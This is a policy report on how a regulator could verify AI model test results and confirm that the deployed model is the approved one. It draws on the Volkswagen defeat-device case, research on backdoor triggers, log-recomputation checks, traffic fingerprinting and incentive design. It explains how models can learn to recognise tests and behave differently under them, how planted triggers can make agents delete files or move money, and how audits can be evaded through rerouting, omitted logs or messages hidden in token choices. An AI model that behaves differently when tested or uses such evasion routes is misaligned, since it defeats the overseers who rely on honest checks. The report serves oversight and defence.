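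A lower score on an unpublished benchmark can also mean that its tasks are harder. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on the public SWE-bench Verified and 44% on CAISI's unpublished software benchmark. CAISI measured almost the same drop for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, from 73% to 41%. The two benchmarks contain different kinds of task, so these figures don't show that either developer trained on the public one.

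Suppose the experts who wrote 500 old test questions write 500 new ones to the same instructions. If a model scores higher on the old questions, it may have seen them in training, or they may simply be easier. To tell which, the regulator needs a reference model that can't have seen the old questions, such as one whose training ended before anyone published them.

| Model | Old questions | New questions | Drop |
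|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's model | 84% | 68% | 16 points |
| Reference model | 61% | 55% | 6 points |

The new questions seem to be about 6 points harder, which leaves 10 points of Larkfield's drop unexplained. If the four scores are independent, the standard error of those 10 points is about 4.1, and chance alone would produce a difference that large only once or twice in 100 comparisons. If each set had only 89 questions, chance would produce one about 30% of the time. The regulator can base its decision on the new score of 68% without proving that Larkfield trained on the old questions.

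A regulator that rewords questions to check for memorization should count changes in both directions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models often fail a question in its original wording and then answer a paraphrase correctly, which memorization can't explain. If a model passes 12 questions only in the original wording and 9 only in the new wording, it is probably just sensitive to wording. A split of 20 to 1 would be very strong evidence that it does better on the original wording.

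*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) warns that a benchmark that is new to every model when created may be partly contaminated a few months later, meaning that models have trained on some of its questions. The paper's own questions stayed off the public web until publication. A regulator can keep its questions secret for longer, but it will still have to pay experts to replace those that leak.

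### What happened with Volkswagen's cars

In a standard laboratory emissions test, a car stands on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen gave its diesel cars software that recognised this test. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software did so using the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It turned the emissions controls fully on during a test and made them less effective in normal driving. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that the company sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States, and that some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

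Official testing missed Volkswagen's defeat devices for years. In the United States, carmakers had to test some cars after sale, and the EPA tested a few dozen more each year. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, notes that neither set of tests indicated a problem. The European system relied more on government testing before sale, as a regulator of AI models would, and it didn't catch Volkswagen either.

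Outside researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit group, hired West Virginia University to drive two Volkswagens and a BMW in California with portable emissions equipment. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, though both were below the limit in the state's laboratory. The BMW met the limit on most routes, which shows that diesel technology could meet it on the road. The study cost about $50,000, according to CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen’s emissions testing defeat device in 2014*, which cites Reuters.

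Volkswagen first told regulators that a software problem had caused the emissions and that a voluntary recall would fix it. The EPA issued its violation notice on 18 September 2015. A week later, Bunker told manufacturers to expect extra tests under normal driving conditions and warned that these might lengthen the process. Daly and Krisher (2015) reported that the extra tests would be done on the road.

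The EU also changed its rules. Since September 2020, each country has had to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered the year before, according to the Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars*. At least a fifth of these checks must measure emissions and verify them under real driving conditions. A country with two million registrations would have to make at least 50 checks, including 10 for emissions. The European Commission can also test cars itself and impose fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle. The Commission had to pay for extra staff and two new laboratories, Just Auto reports.

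For an AI regulator, the equivalent of a road test is to run the model on the kind of work it does for customers, with the same instructions and tools. A language model receives only its inputs, so a tester could in principle make the test identical to real use, which is harder with a car. In practice, it is hard to imitate several days of work in a company's computer systems.

Finding the cause would be harder than it was for the EPA, which eventually found the software that recognised its test. A model's reaction to a test could depend on billions of weights, with no passage of code for an inspector to read. The reaction could also arise without anyone at Larkfield intending it, because models can learn to recognise tests during ordinary training.

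### Hidden triggers

Realistic tests won't help if the model changes its behaviour only in response to something the tester never types. Larkfield's model might refuse every dangerous request except those that contain a particular phrase. A single employee or a supplier of training data could have planted this trigger without the company's knowledge. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of model can hide triggers that no efficient test will find, even with full access to the weights.

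But the regulator may be able to disable a trigger without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. In one of their methods, a program sends the model several random but related inputs instead of the original, and works out the answer from the results, so the trigger is very unlikely to reach the model. Their proofs cover tasks in which the correct answers nearly follow certain mathematical rules, such as a weighted sum. Deciding whether to answer a dangerous request isn't known to be such a task.

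Retraining has weaker guarantees but has worked on language models in the laboratory. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted triggers in a model with 8 billion weights, so that a certain place name or language, for example, would make it delete a file or transfer money. Then, acting as defenders who didn't know the original trigger, they planted a second one and trained the model to ignore it.

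In 115 experiments, planting the second trigger erased the original one about 56% of the time, and then training the model to ignore the second disabled nearly all the remaining originals. When a model had two to four hidden triggers, planting a new one erased only about 36% of them. Traces of a trigger could remain in the model's activations even after the harmful behaviour had stopped.

These triggers came from ordinary fine-tuning, and an attacker could design ones that are harder to remove. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that some triggers survive further training. A regulator that doesn't know the trigger also can't confirm that retraining has disabled it. Retraining the regulator's copy doesn't change the product, so Larkfield would have to sell the retrained version. That version might be slightly worse at ordinary work, and the regulator would have to test it again.

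A defender has somewhat better prospects against triggers planted by an outsider who can only add examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if the trigger's rule enters training only through the labels on those examples, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule by training a copy of the model to learn it. A regulator is unlikely to have such examples before release, although investigators might collect them after an incident. The proof also doesn't cover triggers written directly into the weights, or systems that use an outside program to recognise the trigger. Larkfield could do either, so the regulator would also need to know who could change the weights and the code during development.

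## Checking that the approved model is the one in use

Suppose Larkfield's model passes every test and the regulator approves it. Larkfield then loads it onto thousands of processors in several data centres, and the regulator needs to know that customers are getting the approved model. A company might switch to a smaller or compressed model because it costs less to run. To win customers, it might also switch to a version that refuses fewer requests, which should worry a safety regulator more.

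### Hashes and manifests

The simplest check uses hashes:

1. On approval, the regulator signs the manifest together with a hash of every file on it.
2. Whenever a server in Larkfield's data centre loads the model, a program on that server hashes the files again.
3. The program starts the model only if every hash matches the signed list.
4. Inspectors can visit and repeat the comparison on any server they choose.

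Hashing the weights takes little time. A server that reads 2 gigabytes a second would need about 17 minutes for Larkfield's two terabytes, and several servers can share the work.

A matching hash proves that the files are identical to the approved ones, because nobody knows how to make a different file with the same hash. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that a commitment such as a hash doesn't establish how well the model behaves. The paper also notes that good scores aren't evidence enough that a model is the approved one.

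A compressed copy has a completely different hash even if it behaves almost the same. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), one version of Llama 3 scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge, and a copy rounded to one byte per weight scored 77.8%. If Larkfield wants to serve a rounded copy, the regulator should test that copy briefly and add its hash to the list.

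It is more dangerous when the hash of the weights matches but the behaviour differs. Larkfield could change the standing instructions, add a tool or switch off a filter without touching the weights. Software faults can also change the behaviour while leaving the weights intact. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) recalls a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the most likely tokens from being picked and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The regulator therefore has to check the whole manifest. Even when the manifest matches, behaviour can vary, since a web search tool brings in different pages every day.

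Larkfield could also pass every comparison by keeping the approved files on the servers that inspectors visit and sending customers' questions to others.

### Attestation from the serving machines

If Larkfield served its model from sealed hardware, customers' software could request an attestation, check its hash against the regulator's list, and encrypt the question so that only the attested processor could read it. The answer would then have to come from the approved program, unless somebody had broken the hardware's security. The regulator would still have to inspect the program to make sure it doesn't forward questions to another model.

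The sealed mode slows a busy server only slightly. Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights on one GPU, with and without the sealed mode. Sealing reduced tokens per second by 15% when the server handled one request at a time, but by only 3% when it handled 64.

Developers have their own reasons to adopt this technology. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes tools that make customers' data readable only on servers verified as trustworthy. But attestation offers the least protection against the owner of the building, because Larkfield's engineers would have the physical access needed to extract the signing keys.

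### Comparing answers with a reference copy

A regulator can also test the service without Larkfield's help by sending the same questions to the public service and to its own reference copy, then comparing the answers. If the regulator has agreed not to take the weights away, it can keep the reference copy on its own servers in Larkfield's building.

Answers vary at random, so the regulator has to compare many of them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, asked each model to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, about ten times each. Their test counts the positions at which two answers to the same question have the same token. Suppose two answers from the reference copy agree at 20 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the service also agree at 20, and one answer from each agrees at only 17. The test statistic is

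20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6.

The measured difference between the two sets of answers would be close to zero if both came from the same model. To find out whether a difference of 6 could be due to chance, the regulator can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the difference is 6 or more.

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test typically detected a changed model 77% of the time. The changes included compression and watermarks, which are hidden patterns that mark a text as machine-written. The test also detected retraining more than half the time, even when Gao and colleagues had retrained the model on computer code and tested it on Wikipedia.

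They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. With a 5% false-alarm rate, chance would explain only one or two of these. Some services' answers were further from the original model's than those of an entirely different model would have been.

A company that expects such a test can defeat it. When Cai and colleagues simulated a service that sent 20% of requests to a compressed model, the test did no better than chance. They also found that it detected compression of smaller models less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from the compressed version. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test that estimates what share of a service's requests goes to another model.

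Simpler tests work less well. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its compressed copy, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking the model what it is is also unreliable, because a hidden instruction can make it give another name. Benchmarks have a further weakness, since the company can recognise well-known questions and send only those to the approved model. A regulator should therefore buy access under ordinary customers' names and ask new questions that look like normal use.

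Token probabilities reveal more than text, because compressing a model even slightly shifts them. Different chips and software also shift them a little, so the regulator needs to measure how much variation is normal. Many companies don't show them to customers, but a law could require Larkfield to supply them to the regulator. Larkfield could still calculate them with the approved model whenever it suspected an audit.

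### Recomputing logged requests

The regulator can avoid alerting Larkfield by checking real requests after the answers have gone out. Larkfield keeps a log of every request, with the instructions, settings and answer. Each day it gives the regulator a hash of the log, so Larkfield can't alter an entry later without being caught. The regulator then picks entries at random and reruns them on the reference copy.

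If 1% of requests go to another model, the chance that 300 randomly chosen requests include at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^300 = 95%.

This doesn't depend on how many requests Larkfield handles. If each answer has 1,000 tokens, the rerun would cost about $1.50 at RAND's 2024 price estimate. To find a switch that affects one request in 1,000 with the same confidence, the regulator would need about 3,000 checks. If Larkfield gave an unapproved model to a single customer who sent one request in a million, random checks would almost certainly miss it. The regulator should therefore also search the log for dangerous requests and check more of those.

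The 95% figure depends on the log being complete and the check making no errors. If the check detects only half of the switched answers, the figure falls to 78%. If it also wrongly flags 1% of answers from the approved model, the regulator can expect about three false alarms among its 300 requests.

Some error is hard to avoid because a model's answers to the same request vary even with randomness set to zero. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one request produced 80 different answers. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and that order varies with the chip and with the other requests on the server. One difference early in an answer can change the rest of it.

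Their method, DiFR, doesn't need identical answers. A common way to pick a token at random is to add a random number to each token's score and take the highest total. If Larkfield logs the seed, a number from which a program generates these random numbers, the regulator can recreate them. It feeds the logged answer into the reference copy and calculates for each position

δ = (highest total of any token) − (total of the logged token).

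If the logged token is the one the reference copy would have picked, δ is zero. If the reference copy gives 8.31 to "gate" and 8.30 to the logged word "door", δ is 0.01, which is probably due to rounding. A δ of 5 would be very suspicious. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The reference copy can process the whole answer at once, so checking an answer is several times faster than writing it.

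Karvonen and colleagues tested DiFR on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. Using 300 tokens, it almost perfectly distinguished the original model's answers from those of a version compressed to 4 bits per weight. More subtle compression of the model's working memory took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, so the regulator would have to combine several answers. That is a problem if Larkfield switches models for only 1% of requests, because nearly all the combined answers would come from the approved model.

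A check of the model's activations needs fewer tokens. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the server save a compact record of the 128 largest activations in the last layer after every 32 tokens. Each record takes 258 bytes, so a billion tokens would need about 8 gigabytes. The regulator recomputes the activations and counts how many differ. When nothing had been tampered with, runs on different chips and software had at most 28 mismatches, below the limit of 38. When the researchers secretly added an instruction to praise tacos, there were at least 67.

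Ong and colleagues report no errors in their experiments, but most of the changes they tested were large. They warn that small amounts of retraining and minor changes to the instructions are much harder to detect. This is a serious limitation, because a little retraining may be enough to remove a model's refusals. Their method also can't show that the approved model wrote the text. Larkfield could write an answer with another model, then run the approved model over it to produce the right activations. DiFR would probably catch this, because the approved model would have produced different words, so it makes sense to use both methods.

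The regulator could remove most of the uncertainty by requiring Larkfield to use software that always performs the calculations in the same order, such as the software DeepSeek has published. The reference copy, running on the same kind of chip, should then reproduce every answer exactly, so even one mismatch would need an explanation.

### Why a complete log is hard to get

Larkfield could leave the switched requests out of the log. The regulator can test for this by making secret purchases and checking that they appear in the log. If Larkfield omits 1% of requests at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 purchases will be missing. But a dishonest company would omit requests from particular customers, who might have asked for the unapproved model and would have no reason to complain.

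To find those requests, the regulator needs evidence that Larkfield doesn't control. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre:

1. A device on each outside connection hashes the traffic in blocks and sends only the hashes to the regulator.
2. The developer stores the original data.
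3. The regulator later picks a hash at random, and the developer has to produce data that match it.
4. A secure facility reruns the request and checks the answer, without showing either to the regulator.

If Larkfield sent an answer and left it out of the log, the regulator would hold a hash that Larkfield couldn't explain. Optical splitters give both sides a copy of the signal, so each can check the other's equipment without trusting it.

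Storing a data centre's traffic is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would have at most 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year, which would fit on about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. The drives would cost less than 1% as much as the data centre.

Larkfield could still hide messages inside permitted traffic. The device removes some hiding places by overwriting unused fields in the data packets and releasing the packets on a fixed schedule. The wording of the answers is harder to control, because a rerun has to tolerate small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this tolerance leaves room for 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. With 200,000 busy GPUs, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, easily enough to carry another model's text answers. Reproducing every answer exactly would remove most of this capacity.

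Nobody has yet built the proposed system, although most of its parts are in use elsewhere. It relies on the data centre having no other connection to the outside, which guards would have to ensure, and it can't detect a model running in a different building.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking what a developer declares from finding what it doesn't declare. The second task requires accounting for everything that known data centres do and searching for hidden ones. The paper describes six largely independent layers of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. For example, if a data centre used twice as much electricity as its log could explain, the regulator would know that the log left something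 out.

They think that each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself, but that people could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve several open problems. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner.

Their framework is for agreements between states and for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Larkfield's model needs only about four servers, so a hidden service for a few customers could be far too small for these methods to detect. But a national regulator, unlike a foreign state, can demand invoices, customer contracts and payment records. These could reveal a hidden service, because it has to collect money from somebody.

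### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let Larkfield show that an answer came from the approved weights without revealing them. Larkfield writes the model's calculation as a long list of whole-number equations and uses hashes to commit to the weights and every intermediate result. A random challenge then combines the equations into a few that are quick to check. If even one of the original equations were false, the combined ones would almost certainly fail.

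*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to test results. The developer publishes its scores, a proof for each answer, and a hash of the weights. A customer who doubts an answer can challenge the developer to prove it came from weights with the same hash. The developer can answer customers at once and produce the proof afterwards. A regulator could use the same method to check a developer's reported scores without rerunning the tests.

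Early versions were far too slow. South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove one step of a tiny language model with 250,000 weights. Newer systems are much faster, as the table shows. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, a system from 2024. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a new system and gives figures for FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

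| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 weights | 46 minutes for one token | 0.7 MB | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes for one run | 0.2 MB | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 1.5 minutes for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 19 MB | Yes |

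A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the tokens. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. Proving every answer would therefore be extremely expensive, but proving one randomly chosen answer in 10,000 would raise Larkfield's computing costs by less than 1%.

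These systems have other limitations. Sable's proofs leak a little information, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token of an answer, and it doesn't check random picks. Storage would also be a burden for a model of Larkfield's size. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services, needs at least 32 bytes of stored data per weight, or 32 terabytes for a trillion weights.

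Both systems also require converting the model to use only whole numbers, which changes its answers. Sable's whole-number version of a 32-billion-weight model gave the highest probability to the same next token as the original only 86% of the time. Its versions of two newer models scored within two percentage points of the originals in general knowledge and mathematics. The regulator would have to test the whole-number version, and Larkfield would have to sell it.

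Schemes that need less computation prove only a randomly chosen part of each calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the developer commits to all the activations in about 6 milliseconds, and checking one random path through them takes 12 milliseconds. The unchecked parts could still be wrong, as *Seal, Then Sample* acknowledges about its similar method.

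Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such proofs mainly as a way for users to confirm which model answered them. They seem less useful to a regulator that has a reference copy of the weights, because it can rerun a request with a small fraction of the computation a proof requires. They would help customers and foreign regulators, who don't have the weights. None of these proofs can show that a developer's log is complete.

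### How gambling regulators check slot machines

Gambling regulators have faced a similar problem for decades, because a casino can earn more by secretly changing the software that decides how often a slot machine pays out. In Nevada, the manufacturer submits a new machine and its software, and a laboratory tests them before the state approves them for casinos. The laboratory also records the approved software's digital signature, which works like a hash.

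Inspectors later visit casinos without warning and choose machines to check. They have each machine opened, read the software's signature with a separate device, and compare it with the approved version's signature. Many regulators also put numbered seals on the parts that hold the software, so that inspectors can see whether anyone has replaced a part. Manufacturers need approval to modify the software.

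An insider can compromise the inspectors' own tools. In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer at Nevada's Gaming Control Board, rigged slot machines to pay out when a player inserted coins in a certain pattern. He reportedly did this by tampering with the equipment inspectors used to check the machines. An AI regulator should therefore have more than one team write its checking software, and let outsiders inspect that software.

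A slot machine is easier to check than Larkfield's service because the inspector opens the same machine the player uses. A Larkfield customer can't see which server is answering, and Larkfield could redirect its traffic within seconds of an inspector's arrival. Visits still help confirm what is on the servers, but the regulator must also check the answers customers actually receive.

### Which updates need a new test

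Developers change their products often, so a regulator that demanded a full test for every change would delay security fixes as well as new features. If it demanded none, the approved model could soon disappear. The rules should depend on what a change could do to the model's behaviour. One possible set is:

| Change | Risk | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| More servers of the same kind | Very little | Notice |
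| Stricter filter, or an urgent fix for a jailbreak | Harmless requests blocked, or a new fault | Immediate notice, short retest afterwards |
| Compressed weights, new chips or new serving software | Small changes in many answers | Short retest before use |
| New standing instructions | More or fewer refusals | Short retest before use |
| Looser filter | More dangerous answers reach users | New test of the complete system |
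| New tools, or much more time to work on a task | Greater ability as an agent | New test of dangerous abilities |
| Any further training | Lost refusals or new abilities | New test |

In a short retest, testers could send the model 2,000 new dangerous requests, with the usual limit of 12 compliances, and compare its answers to ordinary requests with those of the approved version. A model that has been trained further needs a full test, even if the training barely changed its weights.

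Nevada allows urgent changes to slot machines to stop cheating or a malfunction, and the manufacturer files the paperwork afterwards. A similar rule for AI should cover only changes that add restrictions, because otherwise Larkfield could describe any update as urgent.

Small changes can add up. Suppose Larkfield's approved model complies with 0.5% of dangerous requests and each update adds 0.1 percentage points. A test of 2,000 requests would usually not detect one such update, but five would bring the model to the 1% limit. The regulator should therefore compare each new version with the one that last passed a full test, and require another full test after a fixed period, such as a year.

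Larkfield could also get some changes approved in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI-based medical devices submit a plan for future changes and how they will test them. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Advance approval works best for predictable changes, such as moving to a new type of chip. It would be hard to write such a plan for training that might give the model new abilities.

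Customers also write their own instructions, connect their own tools and may retrain the model through Larkfield's service. The regulator can't test every combination of these changes, so the manifest should state what customers may change, and the test should include the most dangerous combinations the regulator can find within those limits. Every retrained version has its own weights and hash. Larkfield could automatically test each version's refusals before the customer can use it, and the regulator could check a random sample of the results.

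### When the weights are public

Most of these checks stop working if Larkfield publishes the weights. Users can still check a hash to confirm that they downloaded the approved file, but that doesn't stop anyone from changing their own copy. People can remove the filters, retrain the model to stop refusing, and run it on machines that no regulator knows about. If someone finds a new jailbreak, Larkfield can publish a corrected version but can't withdraw the old one.

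Permission to sell access to a model should not include permission to publish its weights. Before allowing publication, the regulator should test the model without its filters and after retraining, and decide whether that version would be acceptable for anyone to have. It should also leave a safety margin for better tools and retraining methods that appear later.

The regulator can still supervise companies that run public models for others. It could require them to state which version they use, how they have compressed it and what instructions they add. It could then compare the answers their models give with those from the published weights. This would protect customers from careless or dishonest companies, but not from someone who runs a modified copy in private.

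## Making honest submission worth more than cheating

Any of these checks can miss a cheat, so the regulator also has to ensure that a developer can expect to do worse by cheating than by submitting honestly. Penalties are the obvious way. Researchers have also proposed rewards for models that exceed the pass mark, and entry fees that a developer can expect to earn back only if its model complies.

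### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a false report would bring Larkfield a gain G if the regulator missed it. If the regulator catches it, which happens with probability p, Larkfield loses the gain and pays a fine F. On average, cheating then brings in

(1 − p)G − pF,

which is negative only if F is larger than G(1 − p)/p. When three of Larkfield's 40 results are false and the regulator reruns ten, p is 59%. If G is $500 million, the fine has to exceed 500 × 0.41/0.59, or about $350 million.

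If Larkfield could keep the money it had already made, the fine would have to exceed G/p, or about $850 million. The table shows how quickly the required fine rises as detection becomes less likely.

| Chance of catching the cheat | Smallest fine that deters, if the developer also loses the gain | If it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4.5 billion | $5 billion |
| 33% | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
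| 59% | $350 million | $850 million |
| 90% | $56 million | $556 million |
| 99% | $5 million | $505 million |

Existing American fines are far smaller than this. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), so a developer that gained $500 million would still have $499 million after paying it. The original maximum was $10 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, but that would also have been far too low for a gain of this size.

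A fine can instead grow with the gain from cheating. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) mentions that China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover. A fine of five times the gain would deter a developer whenever the chance of detection was above 20%, even if the developer kept the gain.

Das and colleagues study how to divide a limited number of audits among people who may lie, for example about their savings when they apply for benefits. They find that audits should concentrate on the claims that pay the most. If every detected lie cost a developer $1 billion, the regulator would need to check a claim worth $500 million half the time, but a claim worth $50 million only 5% of the time. They also prove that raising the penalty never makes the regulator worse off. However, their model assumes that audits never make mistakes, which won't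 be true of an AI regulator's audits.

If the regulator misses half of the false results it reruns, so that p is only 33%, and can prove a lie by somebody at Larkfield in only half of those it catches, the fine has to exceed about $2 billion to deter cheating. But an honest developer might have a 3% chance of an unexplained gap in its results. If the regulator charged $350 million for every such gap, that developer would pay an average of about $10 million per submission. The largest fines should therefore be for proven lies, and a developer with an unexplained gap should face more testing.

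### Refusal and personal liability

Refusing approval can cost a developer more than a fine would, and the loss grows with the value of the product. If Larkfield's model would earn $100 million a month, a four-month refusal would cost the company $400 million. But the threat of refusal does little to deter a developer whose honest submission would fail anyway, and that developer has the most to gain from cheating. To deter it, the regulator would also have to fine it or delay its later models.

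Fines deter small companies less because a company can't pay more than it has. A start-up with $50 million can lose only that amount, even if the fine is $350 million. If it could gain $500 million by cheating, it would cheat unless the chance of detection was above 91%. The regulator could require a deposit or insurance before release, but this would make it harder for small companies to enter the market.

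Personal liability works with much smaller sums because the people who prepare a report receive only a small part of the gain. If a manager would get a $2 million bonus for the release, a personal fine of $1.4 million outweighs it at the same 59% chance of detection. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 already does something similar for company accounts. It requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports, and one who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the company can't take on for them as it could by reimbursing a fine.

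An AI law could require a named executive to sign the self-report. But prosecutors would have to prove that the executive knew the report was false, which gives executives a reason not to look closely at it. The law could reduce this problem by requiring the signer to carry out specified checks.

### An auction that rewards safer models

Penalties give Larkfield a reason to comply, but no reason to do better than the pass mark. Bornstein and colleagues prove this for a simple mathematical model in which a developer chooses how much to spend on compliance and can't recover the money. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaching the pass mark costs 0.5 and releasing the AI model is worth 0.6 to Larkfield. If Larkfield spends less than 0.5, the regulator bars the AI model and Larkfield loses the money. If it spends 0.5, it gains 0.1, but if it spends 0.55, it gains only 0.05, because the extra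 safety earns it nothing.

So every developer that takes part spends just enough to pass. A developer that values release at less than 0.5 doesn't take part.

Their auction adds a prize for doing better:

1. The regulator announces a pass mark, a deadline and a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval.
2. Developers spend what they choose on compliance and submit their models.
3. The regulator bars every model below the pass mark.
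4. It pairs the remaining models at random. Developers may release both models in a pair, but only the developer of the more compliant one gets the premium.

How much a developer should spend depends on how much its rivals want the premium. If c is the cost of reaching the pass mark and v is the value of the premium to the developer, the best amount to spend is

b = c + vF(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz,

where F(z) is the chance that a random rival values the premium at less than z. Developers that value the premium more spend more, so F(v) is also the developer's chance of winning.

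To get numbers from this formula, Bornstein and colleagues assume that developers' total values are spread evenly and that the premium's share of the total is spread evenly between zero and a half. When v is no more than half of c, the formula becomes

b = c + v² ln(c)/(c − 1).

If c is 0.5 and the premium is worth 0.2 to Larkfield, the second term is 0.04 × 1.386, or 0.055. Larkfield should therefore spend about 0.555. It will win about 55% of the time, so the premium is worth 0.111 on average, and its net gain is 0.6 + 0.111 − 0.555, or about 0.155. Without the auction, its net gain would have been 0.10. If Larkfield spent 0.587, it would win 69% of the time, but its net gain would fall to 0.152.

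The premium can also attract developers that would otherwise stay out. If releasing the model were worth only 0.45 to Larkfield, it would lose 0.05 under the plain pass mark. With the same premium of 0.2, it would gain 0.005.

Bornstein and colleagues calculated that, for simulated developers with randomly drawn values, the auction increased spending on compliance by up to 20% and participation by up to 15%. Their abstract calls the 20% figure a rise in compliance, but it measures spending. In the example above, Larkfield spends 11% more, but its model might become only slightly safer if the last improvements are expensive.

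The proof assumes that safer models always cost more. As evidence, Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers to tell men from women in photographs and measured how much the error rates differed between racial groups. As they raised the minority group's share of the training data from 5% to 50%, their measure of the difference fell from 22.6 to 9.4. Collecting that data costs money, so the assumption is reasonable here, but it fails for a model that cheaply avoids dangerous answers by refusing nearly everything.

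The auction also has practical problems. The two safest models might meet in the same pair, leaving the second-safest without a premium. Bornstein and colleagues suggest repeating the pairing many times and dividing the premium according to wins, or paying developers by rank. Collusion is a harder problem. The proof assumes that each developer acts alone, but so few companies build frontier models that they could agree to spend the minimum and share the premiums.

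In an extension of the auction model, developers can enter the same AI model in repeated auctions and win the premium each time, so they have a reason to submit it before they finish training it. The regulator could limit the number of submissions.

### When gaming is cheaper than complying

The auction rewards whatever the regulator measures. The proof assumes that the measurement is truthful and that developers and the regulator draw their data from the same source. In an appendix, Bornstein and colleagues leave the testing procedure to future work. They suggest that developers could provide the weights or an interface, and that audits and the threat of legal action could keep developers honest.

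Suppose Larkfield can spend 0.1 on training its model to pass the test without making it safer, and the regulator has a 59% chance of noticing and barring the model. Under a plain pass mark, gaming the test would earn Larkfield an average of 0.41 × 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.146, compared with 0.10 for honest work. In the auction, the gamed model would probably also win the premium, so gaming would earn 0.41 × 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.228, compared with 0.155. To deter gaming, the regulator would need a fine of about 0.08 under the plain pass mark and 0.12 in the auction, because the premium raises the return from gaming more than the return from honest work.

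Gaming by some developers also weakens the incentive for others. If half the models that passed were gamed and always beat the honestly submitted ones, Larkfield's best honest spending would fall from 0.555 to about 0.528.

*Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of French and English language models, includes a simple model of this kind of race. Developers choose how much benchmark data to train on. Training on this data benefits a developer only if it uses more than its rivals do, but damages the model's other abilities and risks a penalty either way. Each developer's best choice is the same whatever the others do. If cheating is worthwhile for one developer, it is worthwhile for all of them, and they all end up worse off than if nobody had cheated, because they damage their models and risk penalties without gaining an advantage.

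Companies can end up gaming a test without intending to. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated companies that learned from experience which spending raised their scores fastest. They began gaming the benchmark when it measured something different from what customers needed and spending aimed at the benchmark raised scores faster than spending aimed at customers' needs. A regulator could watch for the same pattern by comparing each model's test score with its record of incidents after release.

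These results suggest that a regulator should get good at detecting gaming before it offers a premium. It could also pay the premium a year after release, when checks on the deployed model have had time to find problems.

### Entry fees and licences that depend on the evidence

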